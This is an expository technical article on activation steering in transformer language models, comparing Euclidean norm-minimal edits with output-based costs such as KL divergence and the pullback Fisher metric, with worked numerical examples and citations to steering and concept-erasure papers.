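# Is the smallest Euclidean activation edit the least disruptive one for language model behavior?

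## What is an activation edit, and what would make it disruptive?

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. While computing these probabilities, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation edit is a deliberate change to one of these lists while the model runs. Researchers use such edits, a practice they call steering, to get more truthful answers, fewer refusals, a different tone or a different verb form without retraining the model.

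An activation edit meant to change one behavior can harm others. Many methods try to prevent this by keeping the edit small, either in Euclidean length or, in some methods, in angle. This assumes that the shortest edit that produces the intended change also disrupts the model least. Testing that assumption requires defining "produces the intended change" and "disrupts the model", since each can mean several things.

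### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes component by component. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Each token gets a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

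Each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An experimenter who adds a vector at layer 10 is therefore using the same operation as layer 10 itself, and all later layers take the sum as their input. From here on, "activation" means the vector for one token position at one layer.

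Before each block, the model normalizes a copy of the activation. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives pseudocode for the standard method, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. For the activation (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.54, so the block receives (0.85, 1.13) before the learned scaling. It receives the same input for (6, 8). The block's input therefore depends on the activation's direction but not its size. Normalization doesn't change the size of the stream itself, to which the block adds its output.

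At the top of the stack the model turns the last token's vector into a prediction. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row with the final activation, coordinate by coordinate, and summing gives that token's score, its logit. The softmax function then converts logits z into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

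An invented model has only four tokens in its vocabulary: "run", "runs", "and" and "quickly". After the prompt "The dogs in the park", it gives them logits of 1.79, 0, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 6, 1, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Since probabilities must sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers at least one other's. Adding the same number to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

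### Steering by adding a vector

Suppose someone wants the model to continue with "runs" where it would have written "run". The usual procedure starts with examples. The experimenter collects contexts that call for third-person verbs and contexts that call for the base form, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a vector v that points, roughly, from "base form" to "third person". On a new prompt the experimenter lets the model run up to that layer, replaces the activation h with

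h′ = h + δ, where δ = αv,

and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), needed only two short prompts. It subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result to the activations for an unrelated prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages such differences over many pairs of texts to reduce noise. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, so subtraction cancels most of what they share. The method then adds the averaged vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

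Directions can also come from a probe, a linear function of the activation h that scores how strongly a concept is present. The score is β·h, the sum of the coordinate-wise products of the probe vector β and h. The model should be more likely to express the concept when the score is higher.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "He is my", with "father", "mother" and "friend" among the possible next words. A perfect edit from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. The shift from "father" to "mother" is the on-target change. Any change in the probability of "friend", or in the relative weight of parents and friends, is off-target.

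### Length, angle and divergence

The Euclidean length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For (3, 4), that is √(9 + 16) = 5. The vector (5, 0) has the same norm but points in a different direction.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of their coordinate-wise products divided by the product of their norms, so for (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

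Two edits of the same Euclidean length can turn an activation by different angles. For example, adding (1, −1) to the activation (3, 4) gives (4, 3). This edit has length 1.41 and turns the activation by 16 degrees. It is an angular edit, meaning that it rotates the activation without changing its norm, which stays at 5. Adding a vector of length 1.41 in the direction of (3, 4) instead gives roughly (3.85, 5.13), which raises the norm to 6.41 but leaves the angle unchanged.

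Both measures look only at the activation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, looks at what comes out. For a distribution p before the edit and q after it,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If p gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Swapping p and q gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Work on steering commonly puts the unedited distribution first, which makes the divergence large when an edit gives a previously likely token a probability near zero.

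### The question in exact form

Park and colleagues state steering as an optimization problem. Among all activations for which the probe's score equals a chosen value c, find the one closest to the original. Under Euclidean distance the solution is the norm-minimal edit, the shortest edit that reaches the target. They see no reason, though, why Euclidean distance should be the right notion of closeness. In a form that also covers earlier layers and other definitions of success, the question reads:

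Among all edits δ with effect(δ) = c, which has the smallest cost(δ), averaged over a set of prompts?

This has no answer until someone fixes three things: the constraint, the cost and the prompts.

The constraint defines what counts as success. A probe score is convenient because it is linear, but it is only a proxy for the model's output, and two activations with the same score can give "runs" quite different probabilities. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also steers verb forms, uses the probabilities themselves. It steers each prompt until the target forms' share of the total probability of base and target forms reaches 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Behaviors such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can't be reduced to a list of word pairs, so they need a looser constraint, such as the probability of the sycophantic answer to a multiple-choice question or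 a rating of free text.

The choice of prompts matters because the same edit can disrupt behavior more on one text than on another. Disruption can be measured on the prompts the edit is meant for or on unrelated ones, which matter because in practice a steering vector often stays on whatever the user asks. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure it on a bank of neutral prompts that shares nothing with the behavioral data, and they state that the measurement is conditional on that bank. It also matters whether δ may vary, because the best single vector for a thousand prompts may not be the best edit for any one of them. Contrastive Activation Addition uses one vector everywhere, while Wang and colleagues compute a new edit for each activation.

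### What to count as disruption

The cost is the hardest of the three to choose, and the right choice is not obvious even in the four-token model. The three imaginary edits below all bring "runs" to 80% of the combined probability of "run" and "runs".

| | run | runs | and | quickly | KL, all tokens | KL, unrelated tokens only | KL, pair counted as one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
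| Edit A | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Edit C | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Edit A is the ideal because it only moves probability from "run" to "runs". Its KL over the whole next-token distribution is still 0.70, because that measure includes the intended change. Wang and colleagues avoid this by dropping the concept tokens, rescaling the others to sum to one and taking the KL between what remains. Edit A then scores zero, but so does edit B, which doubled the probability of both unrelated words and so left their ratio at two to one. Park and colleagues keep "run" and "runs" in the calculation as a single item, which detects the probability that edit B moved to the unrelated words. In the example, the full KL is 0.70 for the intended change plus the figure in the last column, so once the target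 is fixed, the full KL and Park and colleagues' measure rank the edits the same way. With many word pairs, splitting the KL this way requires assuming that the edit shifts every pair in the same proportion.

All three columns concern a single next token. Luo and colleagues extend the full KL over 16 tokens and average it over their neutral prompts. Another option is the loss on ordinary text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the edited model gives to each actual next token in passages people wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Turner and colleagues test a vector meant to make the model talk about weddings by comparing perplexity on sentences about weddings with perplexity on other sentences. Loss on text is quick to compute and can cover many contexts, but it depends only on the probability of the token that actually followed, so an edit could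 redistribute probability among all the other tokens without changing the loss.

Scores on unrelated tasks are closer to what users care about. Panickssery and colleagues test their edited models on ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, protects three such benchmarks while choosing the steering strength, then separately checks grade-school mathematics and loss on Wikipedia text, which the selection did not protect. Benchmarks are coarse, since the model's probabilities can change a good deal before any answer does, and a benchmark in one subject doesn't measure performance in others.

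Finally, one can read whole responses. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 15 measures. They include fluency and relevance to the instruction, which a second language model rates from 0 to 2 each, and tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The paper records side effects as differences from the unedited model on the same prompts. Reading whole responses catches damage that builds up over many tokens, such as an answer that drifts off the subject or never stops. It is also the noisiest option, and the judging model's quirks affect the ratings.

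None of these is the single correct measure of disruption. KL is practical because it is differentiable, and its local approximation, given by the Fisher information matrix, lets one solve directly for an edit that minimizes it. Someone deploying a model would probably give more weight to the tasks and the responses.

### Why comparisons must be matched

An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on every measure above. As any method's strength is reduced, its side effects shrink towards zero along with its usefulness. Suppose method X raises the share of "runs" from 0.14 to 0.3 with an off-target KL of 0.02, while method Y raises it to 0.8 with an off-target KL of 0.10. X's lower KL doesn't show that it is the less disruptive method, because at a lower strength Y might reach 0.3 with an off-target KL of 0.01.

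A fair test is a matched comparison, in which the methods reach the same target before their side effects are compared. Wang and colleagues adjust each method's strength on each prompt until the share of target forms reaches the prescribed level, and they include a prompt in a comparison only if both methods got there. This excludes hard prompts on which one method fails, so it also matters how often each method reaches the target. Matching edits on Euclidean length instead would assume that length tracks disruption, which is what the test is meant to find out.

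Edits can also be matched on disruption and compared on how much they change the behavior. Luo and colleagues adjust every direction until its off-target KL falls between 0.09 and 0.11, then compare how much each direction changes the behavior. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, take the strongest effect available while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. This threshold is a looser match. A method that barely steers passes it easily, so the methods have to be compared by the size of their effect rather than by whether they pass.

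Comparing methods at a single matched point can still mislead if one method is better at low strength and another at high strength. For that reason, Park and colleagues plot off-target change against the target probability achieved, Yang and colleagues plot full curves of side effects against success, and *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) calls for the same in work on feature steering. Picking the best point on such a curve can introduce bias, because a strength may look safe on the data used to pick it partly by luck. Raj therefore chooses the strength on one set of questions, allowing at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of lost accuracy, then measures both the behavior and the losses at that strength on separate questions.

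## What does a norm-minimal edit actually minimize?

A probe vector q gives an activation h the score qᵀh, which is the dot product q·h in matrix notation. Adding δ to h changes the score by qᵀδ, so an edit that raises the score by ρ has to satisfy qᵀδ = ρ. Many edits do. Each is the sum of a part parallel to q and a part at right angles to q. The parallel part produces the whole change in score, so all of these edits share it, and the perpendicular part only adds length. The shortest edit therefore has no perpendicular part:

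δ = ρq/‖q‖²,

where ‖q‖ is the norm of q. The length of this edit is |ρ|/‖q‖.

Geometrically, all activations with the same score lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The vector q is perpendicular to that surface, so the norm-minimal edit moves the activation along q to the hyperplane with the desired score. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses this picture to argue for steering perpendicular to the hyperplane that separates two groups of activations. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applies the formula directly. Its method uses a linear score to measure how well grounded the output is, and edits the activation only when that score falls below a threshold, using the shortest edit that brings it back up.

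The formula leaves out the edit's effect on tokens outside the score. In the four-token model from the previous section, suppose two coordinates of the final activation affect the verb form. Raising either one by 1 lowers the logit of "run" by 0.5 and raises the logit of "runs" by 0.5. Raising the second by 1 also raises the logit of "and" by 1. If the score is the logit of "runs" minus the logit of "run", then q = (1, 1). The score starts at −1.79 and must reach 1.39 for "runs" to have 80% of the pair's probability, so the required increase is ρ = 3.18.

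The norm-minimal edit raises both coordinates by 1.59 and has length 2.25. It also raises the probability of "and" from 0.20 to 0.58. Raising only the first coordinate, by 3.18, is a 41% longer edit that gives "runs" the same share of the pair but raises the probability of "and" only to 0.22. The example is contrived, but the derivation does not rule it out, because the formula uses only q and ρ, and neither contains information about "and".

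### Erasing a concept

Two theorems extend the idea of a smallest edit from one activation to a whole dataset. The first concerns erasure, which aims to remove a concept such as gender from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider affine edits, which multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. They require the edited activations to have zero covariance with the concept label. For a concept with two values, this gives both groups the same mean activation. Among the affine edits that meet this requirement, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between edited and original activations.

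For a two-valued concept the solution simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h)·d, with s(h) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Here d is the difference between the two group means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Σ must be invertible for this form to apply. Every activation moves along d, and s(h) determines how far.

A common shortcut is to project out d, which removes the activation's component along d. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this projection agrees with LEACE when the activations have zero mean, unit variance in every coordinate and no correlations between coordinates. Otherwise, it can move activations further than necessary. For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1 and 4, and d points along (1, 1). After centering, the projection subtracts the average of the two coordinates from each, for a mean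 squared change of 2.5. LEACE gives the higher-variance coordinate less weight. It subtracts 0.8 times the first plus 0.2 times the second from each, for a mean squared change of 1.6.

The theorem assumes finite variances and a known relationship between activations and labels, which in practice is estimated from a labeled sample. It guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for the usual convex losses. Nonlinear classifiers may still detect the concept, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative in one sense, because two groups with equal means can still differ in how their members rank. The same paper describes SPLINCE, a variant that also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of a chosen task. LEACE doesn't have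 to preserve that covariance, so it can weaken it while still making the smallest change in squared distance.

### Steering by matching means

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, prove a similar theorem for steering. They take activations from a source group, such as toxic text, and look for the affine edit that gives them the mean of a target group, such as non-toxic text, at the smallest average squared distance. The answer is a plain translation:

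h′ = h + (μ_target − μ_source).

This is the difference-of-means vector from the previous section, added at strength 1. The theorem gives a reason to use steering vectors that researchers had previously chosen because they worked. It assumes that the experimenter knows which activations belong to the source group, since only those are edited. In their toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues approximate this by editing an activation only if it lies closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

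The theorem minimizes movement in activation space, so the edit's effect on behavior has to be measured separately. In GPT-2 Large, the translation lowered the proportion of completions rated toxic from 0.25 to 0.16 but raised the perplexity of the generated text, measured with the larger GPT-2 XL, from 24.66 to 28.00. A second method, which matches the covariance of the target group as well as its mean, lowered the toxic proportion to 0.09 and raised perplexity to 30.7. Because the two methods steer by different amounts, these figures don't establish which has the better trade-off, but they show that an edit proven to minimize squared distance can still make the text less predictable to another model.

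### When the choice of distance makes no difference

Both theorems use Euclidean distance, so one might expect their solutions to change under another measure. For the translation and for LEACE, they don't.

An inner product generalizes the dot product. It replaces aᵀb with aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives no vector a negative squared length. The squared length of an edit δ becomes δᵀMδ, so two edits with the same Euclidean length can have different lengths under M if they point in different directions. Euclidean length is the special case in which M is the identity matrix.

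Suppose the constraint fixes the whole average shift, so that the edits δ(h), which may differ between activations, must average to a given vector Δ. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Squared length is convex under every inner product, so

E[δ(h)ᵀMδ(h)] ≥ ΔᵀMΔ,

where E denotes the average over activations. Adding Δ to every activation reaches this minimum. The matrix M appears on both sides, and the solution is the same whatever M is. Matching the means fixes Δ, so a different inner product would have given Singh and colleagues the same translation.

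LEACE needs another argument, because a single function has to edit both groups without seeing the labels. The LEACE abstract describes the change as minimal under "a broad class of norms". EleutherAI, a research group, gives a short proof for a version in which the editor does know each label. In coordinates where M is diagonal, the total cost is a weighted sum of one cost per coordinate, and the zero-covariance constraint applies to each coordinate separately. The problem then splits into independent problems, and multiplying the cost of any one of them by a positive weight doesn't change its solution. The same split works for affine edits, since each row of the matrix produces one output coordinate. EleutherAI also extends the result to arbitrary functions of the activation. The covariance matrix in the LEACE formula therefore comes from having to estimate the concept from the activation,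 not from a choice of metric.

These results require M to be the same for every activation. If the penalty for moving in a given direction varies between activations, as it does when the penalty is based on the output distribution, a constant translation may no longer be the best way to achieve the average shift.

When an edit must match covariances as well as means, the choice of objective matters, because many edits satisfy both constraints. Singh and colleagues remark in an appendix that these constraints determine the edit by themselves, but this is incorrect. One can transform the source activations so that their covariance is the identity, rotate them by any angle, and then give them the target covariance. Every rotation satisfies both constraints. Squared Euclidean distance selects one of these edits, and another inner product will generally select a different one.

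Fixing one probe score constrains the edit far less, since in Llama-3-8B the edit can still vary in 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. If an invertible matrix M is used to measure the edit's size, the smallest edit points along M⁻¹q instead of q, so the edit depends on M. Wang and colleagues write that the choice of M is "the entire question".

### The case for Euclidean length

Three reasons support using Euclidean length anyway. The first is that a smooth function changes little when its input changes little. The usual way to make this precise is a Lipschitz bound. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if

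‖f(h + δ) − f(h)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖

for every h and δ. If f stands for the layers after the edit, their output moves by at most K times the edit's length. Any tolerance for disruption then comes with a length below which every edit is safe.

For transformers, the computable bounds are extremely loose. The standard method finds a bound for each component and multiplies or adds these through the network, which assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) reports on transformers with 145 million parameters, trained with constrained weights to keep such a bound finite. A model with a bound below 10 reached only 21% accuracy at predicting the next token. A model that matched an ordinary baseline's 39.4% had a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything about an edit a researcher would make.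 On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation entry in that model exceeded 160, so it was operating far from the worst case.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For inputs of limited size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local bound that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, the measured growth was closer to the fourth root. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the square root by 10 and the fourth root by about 3.

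A tighter bound wouldn't show which edit is least disruptive, because K describes the most sensitive direction. Two edits of equal length get the same bound even if one barely affects the output. The shortest edit has the lowest bound, but a longer edit can still cause less disruption, as in the four-token model. The smoothness argument also applies to other measures of length, because an edit that shrinks towards zero in Euclidean length does so under every inner product. Smoothness is therefore a good reason to avoid large edits, but it gives little reason to prefer one small edit over another.

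A stronger reason is that the norm-minimal edit takes little computation. Once q is known, it requires only a dot product, a division and a vector addition. Wang and colleagues' output-based method needs a few hundred partial forward passes for each case on 8-billion-parameter models, even with their approximations. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but it is a lot of computation for a system that edits every token it generates.

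The remaining reason to use Euclidean length is that it doesn't require a model of side effects, which could be wrong. A symmetric penalty matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million separate entries. If the matrix understates the penalty for some harmful direction, the optimization will tend to produce an edit that uses that direction heavily. Euclidean length avoids this risk, but only by penalizing every direction equally. That is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the directions, provided that "equally" has a meaning independent of how the model stores its activations.

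EleutherAI offers a more careful argument for acting under ignorance. It assumes that the experimenter has labels for a concept and that the model uses an unknown linear probe that predicts those labels better than a constant guess. Every such probe gives a positive score to d, the difference between the group means. For any direction not parallel to d, at least one of these probes would make the edit push the concept the wrong way, so d is the best choice in the worst case. The argument fixes the edit's Euclidean length only to set a scale, and the best direction would be the same under any other inner product. It covers only whether the edit moves the intended concept, not the side effects.

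### Why length depends on coordinates

A designer could multiply the first coordinate of the four-token model's final activation by ten and divide the matching unembedding weights by ten without changing any logit on any prompt. But the probe would become (0.1, 1), because a step of 1 in the enlarged coordinate would have a tenth of its former effect. The shortest edit would then be almost entirely in the second coordinate. If the second coordinate were enlarged instead, the edit would be almost entirely in the first. The table gives each edit in the original units.

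| Coordinate stored at ten times its size | Shortest edit, original units | run | runs | and | quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1.59, 1.59) | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| First | (0.03, 3.15) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Second | (3.15, 0.03) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The three versions compute the same function before the edit, and all three edits bring "runs" to 80% of the pair's combined probability. Yet the probability of "and" after the norm-minimal edit ranges from 0.22 to 0.87. A measure based on the output probabilities would rank the edits identically in all three versions.

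Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that edits and probes transform differently when the coordinates change, even though software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If an invertible matrix A changes h to Ah, an edit v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Turning a probe into an edit therefore requires an inner product, and the formula ρq/‖q‖² implicitly uses the Euclidean one. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also objects to treating the Euclidean inner product as the natural geometry of activations.

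A difference of means is already an edit, so it transforms correctly without any inner product. Wang and colleagues list Contrastive Activation Addition among the methods that assume a Euclidean space. That seems too strong as a description of how the method finds its direction, because subtracting two averages involves no lengths or angles. Experimenters use Euclidean length when they rescale the vector to a standard norm or compare the strength of two vectors by their norms.

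The amount of freedom in a real transformer depends on where one reads the activation. An attention block compares tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Yao and colleagues note that one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing the model's function. Many recent models encode token positions by rotating queries and keys, which reduces this freedom but still lets one rescale different directions by different amounts. Lengths and angles at these sites therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. The same is true of the final activation after normalization, at least in models with separate input and output embeddings, because one can enlarge a learned scale and shrink the matching unembedding weights.

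The choice of coordinates is more constrained in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. Enlarging a single coordinate there would change the root mean square that the next normalization divides by, which would change every other coordinate of the block's input. In a model with RMSNorm, one can still rotate the whole stream and compensate in the weights, but rotations preserve length. Euclidean length is therefore better defined for residual-stream edits than for edits to queries and keys, which makes the coordinate objection weaker. Later layers can still respond very differently to two edits of the same length.

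## How does the output distribution put a cost on an edit?

A cost based on the next-token distribution accounts for how the later layers respond to each direction of an edit. For a single edit, one could run the model with and without it and compute the KL divergence between the two predictions. For small edits in any direction, a formula of the form δᵀMδ from the previous section approximates this divergence, but the model and the prompt now determine M. The derivation starts at the final activation, where only the unembedding and the softmax remain.

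### From logit changes to KL divergence

Let λ be the final activation after the last normalization, and let w(y) be the row of the unembedding matrix for token y, written as a vector. The logit of y is w(y)ᵀλ, so the softmax formula gives

ln p(y) = w(y)ᵀλ − A(λ), with A(λ) = ln Σ exp(w(y)ᵀλ).

The log-normalizer A(λ) is the same for every token and makes the probabilities sum to one. Now add a vector Δ to λ and call the new distribution q. The logit of y changes by w(y)ᵀΔ, and the log-normalizer changes as well:

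ln p(y) − ln q(y) = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w(y)ᵀΔ.

The KL divergence is the average of this difference under p. If w̄ = Σ p(y)w(y) is the average unembedding vector under the current prediction, then

KL(p‖q) = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w̄ᵀΔ.

This holds exactly for edits of any size. w̄ is also the gradient of A at λ, so w̄ᵀΔ is the linear estimate of the change in A. The KL divergence is the true change minus this estimate. Such a gap between a convex function and its tangent is called a Bregman divergence, and Park and colleagues build their geometry of the final activation on it.

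For small Δ, the size of the gap depends on the second derivatives of A. As λ moves, p(y) changes at the rate p(y)(w(y) − w̄), so differentiating w̄ gives

H = Σ p(y)(w(y) − w̄)(w(y) − w̄)ᵀ.

This is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when one draws tokens from the current prediction. Taylor's theorem then gives A(λ + Δ) ≈ A(λ) + w̄ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. Substituting this into the exact formula cancels everything but the last term:

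KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

H is the output Fisher matrix. Fisher information measures how strongly a distribution responds to changes in its parameters, which here are the coordinates of λ. The approximation omits terms of third and higher order. The first-order term is zero, so doubling a small edit roughly quadruples its cost.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) derives the same expansion for changes to a network's weights and notes that KL(q‖p) has the same second-order term. The order of the two distributions therefore matters less as the edit shrinks.

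The formula has a simpler reading. Write u(y) = w(y)ᵀΔ for the change in the logit of y, and ū for the average change under p. Then

ΔᵀHΔ = Σ p(y)(u(y) − ū)².

The cost is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, because the changes don't vary. It is small when only the logit of a very improbable token changes, and large when the edit raises some plausible tokens relative to other plausible tokens.

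### An example with three tokens

Consider a model with three tokens whose unembedding vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). If the final activation is (0, −3.90), the logits are 0, 0 and −3.90, and the probabilities are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

The first coordinates of the unembedding vectors are 1, −1 and 0. Their average under the prediction is 0, so their variance is 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99. The second coordinates are 0, 0 and 1, with variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The covariance between the two coordinates is zero, which gives

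H = diag(0.99, 0.0099),

a matrix with these two numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A step of 0.1 along the first axis produces a KL divergence of approximately ½ × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.005 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when one uses natural logarithms.) The same step along the second axis produces about 0.00005 nats. The exact divergences are 0.00494 and 0.000051, so the approximation is good for steps of this size. The two steps have the same Euclidean length, but the first produces about 100 times as much divergence. It shifts probability between two tokens that the model gives equal probability, while the second step raises the probability of a token that starts at only 1%.

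The costs depend on the current prediction. The next table gives the cost of a 0.1 step at three activations in the same model.

| Final activation | Probabilities | First axis, nats | Second axis, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −3.90) | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| (0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| (3.90, 0) | 0.980, 0.0004, 0.020 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |

In the last row, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the first token, so both steps change the output distribution only slightly and by almost the same amount. No fixed matrix could reproduce the values in all three rows.

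### The plain logit metric

A simpler way to use the unembedding is to sum the squared logit changes of all tokens. If U is the unembedding matrix, this sum is ΔᵀUᵀUΔ. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) uses the matrix UᵀU to measure how far the residual stream moves from layer to layer, and how sharply it turns, in Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. It compares prompts that differ in a word, such as "repeatedly" and "desperately". UᵀU is the same for every prompt and layer, so researchers need to compute it only once per model.

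UᵀU is seriously flawed as a measure of an edit's disruption because it ignores the token probabilities. In the three-token model it equals diag(2, 1), so it always rates a step along the first axis as twice as disruptive as an equal step along the second. The true ratio in the table ranges from about 1 to 100. In a real vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, most of the sum over tokens that forms UᵀU comes from tokens with almost no chance of appearing next.

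The logit metric also counts logit changes that don't affect the softmax output. Adding (0, 10) to all three unembedding vectors shifts every logit by the same amount at any given activation, so the model's predictions stay the same. H stays the same too, since a covariance doesn't depend on the mean. But UᵀU changes from diag(2, 1) to diag(2, 321), so the second axis goes from half the weight of the first to about 160 times its weight. Subtracting the average row from U before computing the metric would fix this, but the result would match H, up to a constant factor, only when all tokens are equally likely.

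Park and colleagues make a related objection to steering work that judges an edit by logit differences. An edit might change the gap between "king" and "queen" while preserving the gap between "king" and "King". The probabilities of all three words can still change substantially, because they also depend on every other logit. The effect of a logit change also depends on the token's starting probability. Raising a single logit by 1 takes a token from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.01 to 0.027.

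### Carrying the cost back to an earlier layer

Most steering takes place further down the stack. Let h be an activation at an earlier layer, and let f be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ = f(h). The Jacobian J is the matrix of f's partial derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of λ changes as coordinate j of h changes. A small edit δ to h therefore shifts the final activation by about Jδ. Putting Jδ in place of Δ gives

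KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

This is the pullback Fisher metric, which Wang and colleagues use to choose edits. The curvature of f doesn't appear in it. Curvature adds a correction of order ‖δ‖² to the shift. Because the cost is quadratic in the shift, this correction affects the cost only at third order in ‖δ‖.

The layers between the edited activation and the final one can reverse the ranking of directions by how much they disrupt the output. Suppose h has three coordinates, and the later layers multiply the first by 0.1, the second by 3 and the third by 0. With the H of the worked example, G = diag(0.0099, 0.089, 0). An edit to the second coordinate of h is therefore nine times as disruptive as an equal edit to the first, whereas at the final activation it is one hundredth as disruptive.

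Wang and colleagues show that one can build G layer by layer. If B is the Jacobian of a single layer, the metric below that layer is BᵀGB, where G is the metric above it. Small distortions can therefore compound. If each layer lengthens or shortens vectors by at most 10%, it can multiply the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero costs by up to (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Twelve layers can multiply it by up to about 120, but the increase may be smaller because one layer may undo the distortion of another.

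G differs between prompts because H depends on the predicted probabilities and J depends on the activations, since attention, normalization and the feedforward blocks are nonlinear. G also differs between positions in the same prompt, since an edit at an earlier token can affect the prediction only through attention. Because G varies, the earlier results on mean-matching and LEACE don't carry over to G.

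The earlier objection about coordinates doesn't apply to G. If a coordinate is stored at ten times its size, the edit becomes ten times larger in that coordinate and the matching column of J becomes ten times smaller, so the cost δᵀGδ stays the same.

### The connection to training loss

Optimization researchers call G a generalized Gauss–Newton matrix. If the actual next token is y, the training loss is −ln p(y) = A(λ) − w(y)ᵀλ. The last term is linear in λ, so the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to λ is H for every y. By the chain rule, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to h is JᵀHJ plus a term that contains the second derivatives of f, weighted by the gradient w̄ − w(y). G keeps JᵀHJ and drops the other term. Martens describes how such matrices are used in training to scale an optimizer's steps in weight space.

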